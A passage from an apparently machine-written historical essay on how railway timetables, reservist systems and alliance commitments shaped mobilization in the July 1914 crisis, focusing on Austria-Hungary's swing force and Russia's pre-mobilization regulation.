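# Mobilization speed and first-mover pressure in the July 1914 crisis, and what they imply for rapid rearmament

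## How railways and reservists shaped mobilization before 1914

The July Crisis was the sequence of diplomatic and military decisions that turned the murder of an Austrian archduke on 28 June 1914 into a general European war by 4 August. Austria-Hungary wanted to punish Serbia for the murder, Germany backed Austria-Hungary, Russia backed Serbia, and France and then Britain came in on Russia's side. In the last week of the crisis, the continental powers called up millions of men and sent them towards their frontiers by rail. Their plans gave whoever started early a first-mover advantage, which is the military gain from starting to mobilize, produce or attack before a rival does.

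Historians still dispute how much mobilization speed mattered in 1914. The British historian A. J. P. Taylor held that railway timetables had imposed the war on Europe's statesmen, a claim that Derrick's *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914* quotes and then qualifies. A similar question applies to future rearmament. If automated industry let states rebuild their arsenals in weeks, would the side that began first again hold a lead worth fighting over? Any answer has to begin with how the armies of 1914 prepared for war.

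### Why the armies needed their reservists

By 1914 the continental powers all used some version of the Prussian recruitment system. Austria-Hungary adopted it in 1868 and Russia in 1874 (David Stevenson, *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, 2016). A young man served two or three years, went home, and stayed liable to recall for a decade or more. The state kept a moderate-sized army in peacetime and could field a huge one in war, provided it had time to find the men, equip them and get them to their regiments.

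The Russian figures show how much of the army was at home on an ordinary day. Luntinen (1984), in *French Information on the Russian War Plans 1880-1914*, worked from the reports that French officers in Russia sent back to Paris. They put the active army of 1912 at 1.23 million men and the reserve at 3.675 million. Infantry units in peacetime stood at half their war strength. Even the covering troops on the western border, who would have to fight first, had only three-fifths to three-quarters of theirs. To fill up the active army the staff needed the four youngest reserve classes, about 400,000 men each, and the older classes went into reserve divisions. France had 880,000 men in its active army and another 3 million in the reserve and the older territorial classes, according to the City of Paris' *War is declared!*

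A regiment in barracks needed reservists to become a full fighting unit. Standing forces, meaning the weapons and units already usable when a crisis begins, could guard a frontier or make a raid, but they could not fight the campaign that the general staffs had planned.

Prussia had made speed the priority in mobilization planning. Luntinen notes that in 1859 Russia took six months to mobilize four army corps (self-contained forces of roughly 40,000 men each). According to HistoryNet, Prussia and its allies moved nearly half a million men to the French border in 11 days in 1870, using nine railway lines. Derrick puts 462,000 German soldiers on the frontier against 270,000 French. Pratt (1915), in *The Rise of Rail-Power in War and Conquest, 1833-1914*, dismissed the supposed perfection of German military rail transport in that war as "merely one of the fictions of history". Pratt was writing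 in wartime London and had no reason to flatter Germany. But even a flawed performance had been good enough to win, and the other general staffs organized themselves on the Prussian model.

### From alert to advance

Getting an army from its barracks to the battlefield took five steps, and contemporaries and later writers have often confused the terms for them.

Mobilization began with an alert, during which a government could strengthen its frontier guard and prepare the railways before calling up anyone. Russia had made this stage a formal legal state in 1913, called the Period Preparatory to War. Germany had a public "war imminent" warning, which it issued at midday on 31 July 1914.

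Mobilization proper came next. It means calling up reservists, horses and equipment to bring an army from peace strength to war strength. General mobilization covers the whole country, while partial mobilization covers only the forces of some military districts. Russia sent the order by telegram, and in 1912 a French captain, Wehrlin, estimated that reservists would see it by the second day at the latest.

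The men next reported to collection points, travelled on to their units and drew their equipment. On Wehrlin's figures, which Luntinen reproduces, Russian infantry and artillery would be complete between the third and ninth days and the reserve troops between the ninth and fifteenth, with a few stragglers as late as the twenty-eighth. In Germany the railways were under the greatest strain in the first two days, when they had to carry reservists while full peacetime passenger trains were still running. The military timetable took over at midnight after the second day. This account of the German railways comes from During's *Strategic Movement by Rail in 1914*, which an American military review abstracted in 1935.

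At the end of that stage a regiment was at full strength but often hundreds of kilometres from any enemy. The fourth step, concentration, was to move mobilized units by rail to their assembly areas near the frontier. The main German concentration began on the evening of 6 August, the fifth day of mobilization, and the fighting troops had all left their trains by 14 August, the thirteenth day. Some units from Pomerania and Silesia spent up to four days in their wagons. A Russian unit needed three to five days to travel from Moscow to Brest and eight from Kazan to Warsaw.

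The last stage was the advance. The trains stopped well short of the enemy, and *Railroads During Mobilization-5*, part of a web history of the German army of 1914, notes that troops often marched another 50 kilometres or more to reach their assembly areas. The mass of the army could not attack until it had assembled there.

Germany sent seven infantry brigades to the frontier on the second and third days of mobilization, ahead of the rest of the army, to protect the areas where the other troops would get off their trains. The brigades left at peacetime strength and filled their ranks after they arrived.

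### Building a military timetable

The German system is the best documented, and it depended on standardized trains. *Railroads During Mobilization-4*, from the same web history, describes a standard military train of 110 axles that could carry 600 tons and travelled at about 30 kilometres an hour. The planners chose that low speed so that a late train could catch up.

A train could leave every 20 minutes on a double-track line, but only every 40 minutes on a single track, because the empty trains had to come back along the same rails. Twenty-minute spacing allows 72 trains a day, but the timetable left a four-hour break in every 24 hours to absorb delays, which cut the number to 60. According to During, planners generally kept to a maximum of 50 each way.

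An active German corps needed about 140 trains and a reserve corps about 85. A wagon held forty men or eight horses, so a corps filled 965 wagons with men and 2,960 with horses. Most corps got 20 trains a day. Each of a corps's two divisions loaded at its own station, one train every two hours, for a total of ten in the working day. At that rate, an active corps took a week to move.

Unloading stations could limit how fast a railway delivered troops. A train that cannot unload blocks the one behind it, so extra track could not make up for a shortage of ramps, platforms and water points at these stations. Derrick mentions nervous French and Belgian observers who noticed very long platforms being built in quiet villages just inside the German border. The platforms had almost no peacetime use, and a trained observer could estimate from them how many troops could arrive there in a day.

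Germany had thirteen independent double-track routes for concentrating its army in the west, and together they carried 660 trains a day. *Railroads During Mobilization-5* gives 660 for each line, which cannot be right because trains would have run about every two minutes on tracks where the timetable spaced them twenty minutes apart. A total of 660 means about 51 trains a day per line, which fits that spacing.

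German planners scheduled 20,800 mobilization trains to carry 2.07 million men, 118,000 horses and 400,000 tons of supplies to the places where units were filling their ranks. The concentration, which then moved the troops to the frontier, used 11,100 trains for 3.12 million men and 860,000 horses. It carried more men than the mobilization, presumably because soldiers already in barracks also had to travel to the frontier. Between 2 and 18 August, 2,150 trains of both kinds crossed one four-track bridge at Cologne heading west, about one every ten minutes.

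Other powers had less railway capacity. Rauchensteiner (2014), in *The First World War*, reports that Russia had five double-track and four single-track lines to its deployment zones, carrying 260 trains a day. Austria-Hungary could send 153 a day against Russia and 112 a day on the four lines towards Serbia. A Russian corps needed 128 to 142 trains, about as many as a German one, but a Russian double line carried only 32 a day and a single line 8 to 16. Moving one corps therefore took about four days on a double line and between eight and eighteen on a single line. Several corps had to share each line.

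Nobody could improvise a railway concentration, because each train took a slot that another could have used and needed wagons, an engine, a crew, and a stop with water ready for the horses. Germany's concentration used 165,000 closed wagons and 60,000 flat ones, many of which started out in the wrong part of the country. In the first four days, the railways also moved 530 locomotives between districts to put them where the plan required. The Railway Section of the General Staff prepared the plan with 26 regional commissions, each pairing an officer with a civilian railwayman, and revised it every year. It included lists for the railways of which units would move on which day, and lists for commanders of when and where their men would board, get off and water their animals. The staff printed the papers for the first four days in peacetime and kept them under seal.

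The slow revision of the railway timetable is the strongest evidence that redirecting an army overnight would have been very difficult. In the autumn of 1913 the professionals of the Railway Section began recalculating the timetable for a speed of 40 kilometres an hour instead of 30, and they had still not finished in August 1914.

The railways were least flexible in the first fortnight of mobilization, which was also when politicians most wanted room to manoeuvre. From the tenth day, Germany began collecting empty trains behind the western front, eventually enough to move seven corps wherever the command wanted them.

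### The railway race

The number of trains that could run each day determined how fast an army could mobilize, so states built more track. Ham's *War by train timetable* takes its count of the lines running to the Franco-German border from the main study of the subject, Stevenson (1999), *War by timetable*. In 1870 Germany had nine lines and France had four. By 1886 France had twelve and Germany nine, and by 1913 France had sixteen and Germany thirteen. Europe's total track grew from 105,000 kilometres in 1870 to 290,000 in 1914, though most of it would have been built for trade anyway.

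The military share is harder to isolate. According to Mitchell's *The Great Train Race* (1992), the French building plan of the late 1870s included almost 8,000 kilometres of line that would double as a covert military network. Prussia bought nearly every railway north of the river Main. Despite the rivalry, from about 1900 France bought a third of its locomotives from Germany.

Stevenson judges that France may have equalled or overtaken Germany in transport capacity by 1890. After that, Russia unsettled Berlin. In 1910 the Russian army adopted a territorial mobilization system that let it move faster from peace to war strength, and Stevenson thinks this reform has the best claim to be the "starting pistol" of the pre-war land arms race. German and Austrian staffs focused on this speed, even though Russia moved troops back from the frontier at the same time and its 1910 concentration plan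 was cautious.

In December 1913 France and Russia agreed that French lenders would provide 2.5 billion francs and Russia would build 5,330 kilometres of strategic railway between 1914 and 1918, by Ham's figures. Stevenson writes that by 1917–18 this would have brought Russia's mobilized divisions to the deployment zone up to 30 per cent faster. For that figure, Stevenson cites letters to the German chancellor from Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German General Staff. It is therefore good evidence of German fears and motives, but weaker evidence of what Russian contractors would have delivered.

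Most of the new lines had not been built when the war began. Stevenson points out that the arms race of 1910–14 was mainly about trained manpower, and that the heavy spending on railways and fortresses would have followed later. In July 1914, people were worried about the future, when much of the railway race would take place. Stevenson calls the armaments race and the shifting balance a necessary condition of the war but by no means a sufficient one. A similar race in 1887–93, with similar tension, did not lead to war, which supports his caution.

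### How fast each army expected to be ready

Historians freely quote the estimates of mobilization time that circulated among all the staffs, but these estimates do not all measure the same thing. The Russian staff's figures below come from Sergeev's *Pre-war Military Planning (Russian Empire)* (2014).

| Army and date | Time | Who reckoned it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 1882 | 50–70 days | Russian staff, reported by the French attaché | Start of mobilization to readiness to fight |
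| Russia, 1906 | 30 days | German intelligence | Mobilization of the Russian forces |
| Russia, 1911 | 16–18 days | Russian General Staff | "Mobilization period", discussed with France as the time before Russia could attack |
| Russia, 1912 | 3–4 weeks | Captain Wehrlin | Rail concentration of the army in the west |
| Russia, 1913 | 13–15 days | Russian General Staff | Same as the 1911 figure |
| Russia, 1913: Caucasus and Turkestan troops | 40 days | Russian General Staff | Arrival of these extra contingents in the war theatre |
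| Germany, by 1913 | About 12 days | Russian General Staff | Readiness of German forces against Russia |
| Austria-Hungary, by 1913 | 16 days | Russian General Staff | Readiness of Austro-Hungarian forces against Russia |
| France, 1911 | 12th day | French General Staff | Start of an offensive against Germany |
| Germany, 1914 (actual) | 13th day | During | Fighting troops off their trains in the west |

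Russia did get faster between 1906 and 1913, but probably not twice as fast, as the table suggests. The army recovered from its defeat by Japan in 1904–05, and the reform of 1910 and new track helped. However, the 30 days were an enemy's guess about an army fresh from defeat and revolution, while the 13 to 15 days were Russia's own figure, from years when its ally was pressing for an early attack on Germany. Wehrlin, counting trains, still expected the full concentration to take three to four weeks.

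In July 1912 General Zhilinskii, the Russian chief of staff, told his French counterpart, Joseph Joffre, that Russia would attack Germany with at least 800,000 men and that the Germans would feel the offensive after the fifteenth day. Luntinen notes that this did not mean 800,000 men would be attacking on day fifteen. The fair reading is that by 1913 Russia could strike with part of its army in about two weeks, only a few days behind Germany, but needed a good deal longer to bring up the rest.

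### The alliances and the convention of 1892

Treaties linked one country's mobilization to another's. Germany and Austria-Hungary became allies in 1879 and formed the Triple Alliance with Italy in 1882. France and Russia, each isolated, formed an alliance between 1891 and 1894. Britain settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, but no treaty required it to fight alongside either. Russia backed Serbia without a formal alliance.

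A secret military convention set out the practical commitments of the Franco-Russian alliance. Generals Raoul de Boisdeffre of France and Nikolai Obruchev of Russia signed it in August 1892, and their governments ratified it at the turn of 1893–94. If Germany attacked France, or Italy did so with German support, Russia would attack Germany with all available forces. France would do the same if Germany attacked Russia, or if Austria-Hungary did so with German support. France would send 1.3 million men against Germany and Russia 700,000 to 800,000, so that Germany would have to fight in the east and the west at once.

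A separate article set a much lower threshold for mobilization. If any member of the Triple Alliance mobilized, France and Russia were to mobilize all their forces immediately, without consulting each other, and move them as close to the frontier as possible. Read literally, this obliged France to call up its whole army if Austria-Hungary mobilized over a Balkan quarrel. Luntinen shows that the French saw this danger and tried to have the convention aimed at Germany alone, because they had no interest in Austro-Russian rivalry. Russia refused, fearing that Germany would let Austria-Hungary wear Russia down and then step in.

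The treaty's text still left a gap between mobilizing and attacking, but the day after the signing Boisdeffre told Tsar Alexander III that mobilization was a declaration of war, because it forced one's neighbour to do the same. He compared a state that did nothing while a neighbour gathered a million men on its border to someone with a pistol in his pocket who lets another man put a gun to his forehead. The Tsar answered that he understood it the same way. This was Boisdeffre's interpretation and not a clause of the treaty, though it matched what the two staffs had been planning. A year earlier he and Obruchev had agreed that war should start on the first day of mobilization, and Obruchev meant to send cavalry across the border at once to disrupt the enemy's call-up and concentration.

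### Preemptive and preventive war

Obruchev's plan for the cavalry follows the logic of preemptive war, in which a state attacks because it believes the enemy is about to attack and that striking first brings an advantage. Days matter because an army caught half-mobilized, with its reservists still on trains, is far weaker than it would be a week later.

A state fights a preventive war because it expects the balance of power to be worse for it in later years, even if nobody is about to attack. In 1870 Moltke's uncle, also named Helmuth von Moltke and then the Prussian chief of staff, thought it better to fight France at once than to wait for the French to enlarge their army and modernize its weapons. German generals could make a similar case in 1914, because Russia's railway and army expansion was due to be completed around 1917. Stevenson does not find conclusive evidence that Germany had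 rearmed in order to provoke a general war, but accepts that its leaders had been considering that option since at least 1912.

Railways strengthened both the preemptive and the preventive motives for war. Mobilization timetables made a head start of a few days valuable, while the railway building programme made the next few years look threatening. The distinction still matters in practice, because reassurance that the other side is not mobilizing now can calm the fear of an imminent attack but not the fear of being in a weaker position later.

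### The crisis day by day

| Date (1914) | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 June | Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb, kills Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and his wife in Sarajevo. |
| 5–6 July | Kaiser Wilhelm II and Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg promise Austria-Hungary German support. |
| 23 July | Austria-Hungary gives Serbia an ultimatum with a 48-hour limit. |
| 24 July | Russia's Council of Ministers agrees in principle to a partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary. |
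| 25 July | Serbia mobilizes and accepts part of the ultimatum. Austria-Hungary breaks off relations and orders partial mobilization. |
| 26 July | Russia begins the Period Preparatory to War. |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia. |
| 29 July | Austro-Hungarian guns shell Belgrade. Tsar Nicholas II approves general mobilization, then withdraws it in the evening. Russia orders partial mobilization. |
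| 30 July | Nicholas II approves general mobilization again, and the orders go out that evening. |
| 31 July | Austria-Hungary orders general mobilization. Germany issues its "war imminent" warning and sends ultimatums to Russia and France. |
| 1 August | France and Germany order general mobilization. Germany declares war on Russia. |
| 2 August | German troops occupy Luxembourg. Germany demands passage through Belgium. Britain orders full naval mobilization. |
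| 3 August | Belgium refuses the German demand. Germany declares war on France. |
| 4 August | German troops enter Belgium. Britain orders its army to mobilize and declares war on Germany. |

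## Austria-Hungary: war declared before the army was ready

Austria-Hungary ordered partial mobilization on 25 July and declared war on Serbia three days later. It was the first great power to do either, but its army could not attack until about 12 August. In the meantime, the other powers mobilized, and Austria-Hungary assigned a quarter of its army to the wrong front.

### Three groups for two possible wars

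Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, chief of the Austro-Hungarian General Staff, had to plan without knowing whether he would fight Serbia to the south-east, Russia to the north-east, or both. According to Günther Kronenbitter's article in 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the war, Conrad divided the army's 48 or so infantry divisions into a group for Serbia, a group for Russia, and a swing force called the B-Staffel ("B echelon"), which could be sent to either front.

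| Group | Armies | Infantry divisions | If Russia stayed out | If Russia came in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal Group Balkan | Fifth and Sixth | 8 | Attack Serbia with the B-Staffel | Defend the Serbian border |
| A-Staffel | First, Third and Fourth | About 28 | Not mobilized | Go to Galicia and attack the Russians |
| B-Staffel | Mainly the Second | 12 | Join the attack on Serbia | Go to Galicia with the A-Staffel |

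Richard Lein explains in *A Train Ride to Disaster* that the army could not hope to outnumber the Russians in Galicia, the Austrian province facing Russian Poland, so Conrad meant to attack before they had finished assembling. The twelve divisions of the B-Staffel made up 30 per cent of the force he counted on for that attack. But the eight divisions facing Serbia also needed those twelve to attack.

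The difficult case was Russia entering the war after the B-Staffel had started south. In April 1914 Conrad told Emperor Franz Joseph that it would be best to send the force north before the fifth day of mobilization, and that the switch had to happen before the sixteenth. Historians disagree about what the railway experts had told him. According to Lein, the General Staff's railway office promised that it could change plans within fifteen days without delay. Rauchensteiner writes in *The First World War* that Conrad ignored the office's objections. Stone (1966), in *Moltke-Conrad*, cites a December 1913 staff paper that confirmed the existing arrangements, which suggests that any objections had not changed the official position.

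### Why Vienna declared war on 28 July

Vienna had already let most of July pass. Williamson (1993), in *Confrontation with Serbia*, traces much of the delay to the harvest. Conrad had introduced midsummer leave so that serving soldiers could go home to help bring in the crops. On 6 July his aides reported that large parts of the units at Zagreb, Budapest, Cracow, Graz and other garrisons were away. He cancelled future leave but let the current leave run until 25 July, because recalling the men would have caused chaos on the railways and shown every government in Europe what Vienna intended.

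The Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, opposed war until 14 July. Williamson thinks the foreign minister, Leopold Berchtold, knew about the army's harvest leave and so was in no hurry to persuade him. Berchtold then delayed the ultimatum until 23 July so that it would reach Belgrade after France's leaders had left St Petersburg at the end of a state visit.

The mobilization order of Saturday 25 July covered the Minimal Group, the B-Staffel and an extra corps from Graz, which Conrad added because he distrusted Italy and feared that Czech troops might mutiny. In all, eight of the army's sixteen corps were to mobilize. The first official day of mobilization was Tuesday 28 July. Regulations required an alarm period of at least 24 hours before it, to watch the borders and railways. Reservists had the first day free to put their private affairs in order, but some went straight to barracks,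 found no beds ready and camped outside. By Rauchensteiner's figures, large units would be ready for operations between the fifteenth and eighteenth days of mobilization, or 11 to 14 August.

On 26 July, Conrad gave Berchtold much the same date. In an exchange Yellin quotes in a blog post, Berchtold asked Conrad when he wanted the declaration of war, and Conrad said about 12 August, when operations could begin immediately. Berchtold answered that diplomacy would not hold that long.

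That answer is the best clue to why Austria-Hungary declared war so early. Britain had proposed a conference of ambassadors, and two more weeks of peace would have given the powers time to press Vienna to compromise. Berlin also expected quick action. Declaring war made mediation much harder and showed Germany that Austria-Hungary was serious, although it brought the attack no closer. Conrad told the Germans shortly afterwards that he could not start before 12 August, and they were furious, according to a copy of Wikipedia's account on RallyPoint.

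Fighting on the border did not force Berchtold to declare war either. His draft of the declaration mentioned a Serbian attack on Austro-Hungarian soldiers near Temes Kubin, but he doubted the report and left it out of the final text, as Kronenbitter recounts in *Amnesia and Remembrance*.

### The railways to Serbia and Galicia

Russia could run 260 trains a day to the front, enough to deliver nearly two corps, while Austria-Hungary could run 153. If an Austro-Hungarian corps needed as many trains as a Russian one, Conrad could deliver little more than one corps a day. His railway office calculated that Austria-Hungary would fall further and further behind from the fifteenth day of mobilization.

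The trains were also slow. Planners assumed a speed of about 25 kilometres an hour because most carriages lacked continuous brakes, which work along the whole length of a train. Rauchensteiner estimates that the railways had to move about 1.5 million men, a million horses and 200,000 tonnes of supplies in all.

Conrad had made the task harder by moving the assembly areas in Galicia back to the rivers San and Dniester. The move shortened the journey and made the assembling troops less vulnerable to disruption by Russian cavalry. It also protected him against the damage done by Colonel Alfred Redl, a staff officer who had sold mobilization plans to Russia before he was exposed in 1913. But some of the new unloading stations had platforms too short for a standard train of fifty carriages, so crews had to shunt each train back and forth. Lein adds that the railway office was still working the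 spring 1914 changes into its timetable when the war began.

Few railway lines connected the two fronts, so troops sent to the wrong one would need a long time to reach the other. Stone blames the shortage on Hungarian governments, which wanted a self-contained network and obstructed links with the Austrian half of the monarchy.

### Why the swing force went south

On 30 July, as reports of Russian mobilization came in, Conrad asked Franz Joseph for general mobilization. The Emperor ordered it on 31 July, but the railway office wanted 24 hours to prepare and set 4 August as the first day of mobilization against Russia. The head of the office, Colonel Johann Straub, had recommended 1 August for the order, yet Conrad told Berchtold that 31 July would be better. Stone finds this odd and wonders whether Conrad wanted to leave Berchtold less time to negotiate.

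Conrad and his staff discussed the B-Staffel until almost midnight on 31 July, as the German General Staff pressed them to treat the Balkans as a sideshow. Straub told them that the railways could not cope with a sudden change in the Second Army's direction. He argued that even the troops still waiting to leave could not go straight to Galicia, because one regiment of a brigade might arrive in Serbia while another was on its way to Galicia. He also promised that the troops would reach Galicia on time after a detour through the Balkans. Straub wrote in his logbook that he had told Conrad the change would be a "catastrophe" and technically impossible. Conrad let the deployment continue, and only the Graz corps and parts of one other corps went directly to Galicia.

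Very little of the army had moved by then. Rauchensteiner counts 31 trains leaving for the Balkans on 30 July and 42 on 31 July, about a third of the 224 that the lines towards Serbia could carry in two days. He equates them with roughly four divisions, but he must mean parts of divisions, since a German corps of two divisions needed 140 trains. Straub's list shows the vanguards of four divisions and about a third of two others. Stone estimates this came to 15,000 men. The twelve divisions of the B-Staffel would have had about 240,000 at full strength.

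The lines to Galicia were also free. General Béla von Lengyel pointed out in 1964 that the A-Staffel's trains were not due to start before 7 August. The B-Staffel was mobilizing several days ahead of it and could have used those lines first. Stone calls this argument "unanswerable". Rauchensteiner accepts that the army could not have brought whole units back to barracks, because their towns had just seen them off with flowers and brass bands. But he thinks the staff could have halted and redirected trains, bringing the troops to Galicia at least a week sooner.

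Lein gives more weight to the technical problem. The timetable was rigid, and neither Conrad nor the railway office had ever considered running two deployment plans at once. In Lein's account, Conrad did order the B-Staffel's trains to stop and turn north, but gave up the idea when the railway office said it could not be done.

Rauchensteiner is more suspicious of Conrad. Straub's advice suited Conrad, who knew that the Emperor wanted to defeat Serbia first and still hoped to do so quickly enough to free troops for Russia. Stone suspects that some staff officers shaped their technical advice to fit their wish to destroy Serbia, but his evidence is thin. It includes a logbook entry for 29 July in which Straub and two colleagues discussed the Russian mobilization and noted that they agreed, without recording their views.

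On balance, the railways did not force Conrad to send the B-Staffel south. Straub had no timetable ready for the switch, and one drawn up overnight might well have failed. But the General Staff had treated the switch as part of its plans since at least 1909. 31 July was also only the fourth day of mobilization against Serbia, which was within even Conrad's stricter limit. Conrad also had earlier chances to hold the force back. Rauchensteiner writes that from 28 July no halfway informed person could doubt that Russia would intervene, and almost all of the B-Staffel was then still at its home stations.

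The Second Army gathered in Syrmia, north-west of Belgrade. On 5 August Conrad ordered it to Galicia, but the A-Staffel needed the railways first, and the Second Army's trains were not due to start north until 18 August. Lein writes that most of the army was not expected in Galicia before the beginning of September. By then the Russians had driven the Third Army out of Lemberg, the main city of eastern Galicia. Conrad ordered a general retreat on 11 September, after losing about 350,000 men on the Russian front in less than a month. The Second Army might not have prevented the defeat, which Lein also blames on poor reconnaissance and infantry attacks without covering fire. But it spent most of August too far from Galicia to help, and it had too little time in Serbia to make a difference there.

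### "Halt in Belgrade"

The blog post *July 28* (2014) recounts that Kaiser Wilhelm II read Serbia's reply to the ultimatum on the morning of 28 July, called it "a great moral victory for Vienna" and saw no remaining reason for war. He suggested that Austria-Hungary occupy Belgrade, which lay on the border, and stop there while the powers negotiated. This would give Vienna a visible success and a guarantee that Serbia would keep its promises, and Russia could see that Serbia would survive as a state. Britain made a similar proposal, and Bethmann Hollweg urged restraint on Vienna on 30 July. But Austria-Hungary had already declared war by the time the Kaiser's idea reached Vienna.

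Slow mobilization made the proposal harder to carry out. Austro-Hungarian guns could shell Belgrade on 29 July, but the large units needed to occupy the city securely would not be ready for another two weeks.

The war plan was an even greater obstacle to an early occupation of Belgrade, and faster mobilization alone would not have overcome it. Earlier imperial armies had crossed the Danube and taken the city quickly, but Conrad's main attack was to come from Bosnia in the west, through wooded hills and gorges, while the Second Army tied down Serbian troops around the capital. His armies would occupy Belgrade only after they had taken large parts of Serbia, and Rauchensteiner concludes that this made a halt in Belgrade impossible. Kronenbitter notes in 1914-1918-online that troops massed in the west could also protect Bosnia from a Serbian attack.

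It is also doubtful that Vienna wanted to stop there. Berchtold's aide Alexander Hoyos recalled in 1919 that Russia's mobilization had cut short discussion of the British proposal, but he was writing from memory and had good reason to blame Russia. Trachtenberg, writing with Jervis and others in the forum *New Light on 1914?* (2017), is astonished by how little attention the continental governments gave to the terms of a possible settlement.

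Russia was unlikely to wait while Austria-Hungary assembled an army on Serbia's border, even though the two weeks before Conrad could attack theoretically left time to negotiate. Russia ordered partial mobilization the day after the declaration of war.

### The cost of being slow

Williamson argues that action earlier in July might have won some tolerance from a divided British government. Instead, waiting gave Serbia and its supporters time to prepare. By mid-July the German ambassador in London had told the Foreign Office that Austria-Hungary was planning something against Serbia, and the news soon reached France, Russia and Belgrade. Russia began military preparations before Vienna had broken off relations with Serbia. Austro-Hungarian intelligence was slow to see how far these had gone, partly because Redl's betrayal had wrecked its spy network in Russia. This lengthened the detection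 delay, the time between one side starting to prepare and the other side noticing and starting too.

Harvest leave explains only part of the lost time. Even with every soldier in barracks, Austria-Hungary could not have attacked until about 18 days after ordering partial mobilization. If Vienna had given the order on 7 July, it could have attacked around 25 July, and Russia would have had those 18 days to respond. Seizing Belgrade by surprise would have required a standing force strong enough to act without reservists, and Conrad's plans did not provide for one.

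Austria-Hungary's slowness did not make the crisis safer. It ruled out a quick, limited occupation of Belgrade that might have ended before the other powers mobilized, although nobody can know whether Russia would have accepted one. The long build-up that happened instead gave Russia a reason to arm and the time to do it.

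## Russia: from secret preparation to general mobilization

Russia's soldiers had farther to travel than anyone else's, and its generals feared starting too late above all else. In 1913 Tsar Nicholas II approved a regulation that let the army prepare for war before he ordered any mobilization. Russia put it into effect on 26 July 1914 and had moved on to general mobilization by 30 July. Germany responded with an ultimatum the next day, so much of the argument over Russia's share of responsibility for the war concerns those five days.

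### The Period Preparatory to War

Russia had to move a reservist 1,000 kilometres, compared with 300 in Germany, according to Krivopalov (2026) in *The Signaling Function of Nuclear Deterrence and Some Non-Obvious Historical Parallels*. Russia's thinner railway network made this harder. Cvetkovski (2014), in *Railways (Russian Empire)*, counts 13 lines on the Russian side of the border and 32 on the German and Austro-Hungarian side.

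New railways would take years, so the General Staff tried to gain time by starting its preparations earlier. A commission under General Alexander Lukomskii had drafted the Regulation on the Period Preparatory to War by May 1912, and the tsar approved it on 15 March 1913. Sergeev shows that the draft predates the Balkan crisis of late 1912, to which Krivopalov traces the idea. During that crisis, Austria-Hungary called up reservists without announcing a mobilization, and the Russian staff worried that it might miss the next such move. The crisis may have sped up the regulation's approval.

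Before it could be invoked, the regulation required the ministers of war, the navy and foreign affairs to agree that war was inevitable. An extraordinary cabinet meeting then considered their decision, and the tsar gave final approval. The planners estimated that applying it on the western border would cost about 50 million roubles, shared among five ministries.

Once the period began, the army could bring troops back from summer camps, guard railways and finish urgent track repairs. It could also collect horses and wagons, mine harbours and move covering troops up to the frontier. The most provocative step permitted was calling up reservists in the border districts for "training", because this brought in some of the same men as an open mobilization, under a less alarming name.

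Otherwise, the army would have had to do all this work in the first days of mobilization. A regiment on manoeuvres could not absorb its reservists until it had returned to its depot, and a station full of freight wagons could not load troop trains. Clearing these obstacles beforehand let the army begin calling up men as soon as the open order came. Russia was still not in a position to attack, because most reservists were at home and concentration had not begun.

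### Schedule 19 and its two variants

The army would then follow Mobilization Schedule 19, which the generals had agreed on in 1912 after a long dispute. The cautious plan of 1910, Schedule 18, assembled the armies well back from the frontier. General Mikhail Alekseev of the Kiev Military District wanted to attack Austria-Hungary instead, taking Budapest and then Vienna. Yuri Danilov, the quartermaster-general, wanted to strike East Prussia during the roughly sixty days when he thought most of the German army would be fighting in France. Schedule 19 provided for both attacks, which were to begin before general mobilization was complete.

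Schedule 19 had two variants. Variant A assumed that Germany would send its main force against France. Russia's First and Second Armies would then face Germany, while the Third, Fourth, Fifth and Eighth assembled against Austria-Hungary. Variant G covered a German attack on Russia, which the staff thought less likely, and would send the Fourth Army to the German front as well. Sergeev mentions a Schedule 20, ratified in 1913, that largely repeated the plan, but the army followed Schedule 19 in August 1914.

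Variants A and G differed in where the armies would go after mobilizing. Both assumed that Russia would call up its whole army and fight Germany and Austria-Hungary at the same time. In July 1914, Russia's diplomats wanted to mobilize against Austria-Hungary while staying at peace with Germany, but neither variant provided for this.

### The decisions of 24 and 25 July

Sergei Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, complained that Austria-Hungary had shown Russia its ultimatum 17 hours after delivering it in Belgrade (Sazonov 1914, in *The July Crisis*). That left 31 hours of the 48-hour limit. He considered some of the demands impossible to carry out and others incompatible with the dignity of an independent state.

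Before the ministers met on 24 July, Sazonov asked the chief of the General Staff, Nikolai Yanushkevich, about mobilizing against Austria-Hungary alone. Yanushkevich, who had held the post only since March, agreed. He told Sergei Dobrorolsky, the head of the mobilization section, to prepare the order, but Dobrorolsky objected at once.

The Council of Ministers met that afternoon. Its most influential member, the agriculture minister Alexander Krivoshein, wanted to show Germany that Russia had no more concessions to make. Russia had backed down over Bosnia in 1909 and over Serbia's claim to an Adriatic port in 1912. The ministers decided to stand by Serbia even at the risk of war, but they advised the Serbs not to resist an invasion and to trust the great powers. They agreed in principle to mobilize the Kiev, Odessa, Moscow and Kazan military districts, which would provide thirteen army corps,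 but not the districts facing Germany.

Nicholas II presided over a second meeting on 25 July and confirmed these decisions. Partial mobilization would follow only if Austria-Hungary used force against Serbia, and Sazonov would choose the date. But the Period Preparatory to War would begin the next day throughout European Russia. Its secret measures therefore extended to the German border, an area the proposed partial mobilization was designed to avoid.

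Under the regulation, the three ministers could begin the period only if they thought war was inevitable. They probably did not all think so on 25 July, since they were still making partial mobilization depend on what Austria-Hungary did next. More likely, they used the regulation as a precaution.

### Could Russia mobilize against Austria-Hungary alone?

Danilov was away when the ministers chose partial mobilization, and on his return he opposed it as firmly as Dobrorolsky did. The French ambassador, Maurice Paléologue, later recalled a Russian official telling him on 29 July that the staff objected because mobilizing only the thirteen corps would disrupt general mobilization and leave Russia unable to defend its borders in Poland and opposite East Prussia if Germany then joined in.

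The strongest part of the objection was geographic. The Warsaw Military District bordered both Germany and Austria-Hungary. Variant A placed the armies against Austria-Hungary on a line through Ivangorod, Lublin, Kholm, Dubno and Proskurov, and the first three were in the Warsaw district. Russia could not deploy properly against Austria-Hungary without mobilizing the district, but doing so would mean mobilizing on the German border.

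A partial mobilization could also disrupt a later general one. Some units drew reservists from outside their own district, so a partial call-up could send men to one regiment when the general plan needed them in another. The two fronts shared wagons and track. If thirteen corps were already moving under an improvised timetable, the trains for a general mobilization might be in the wrong places.

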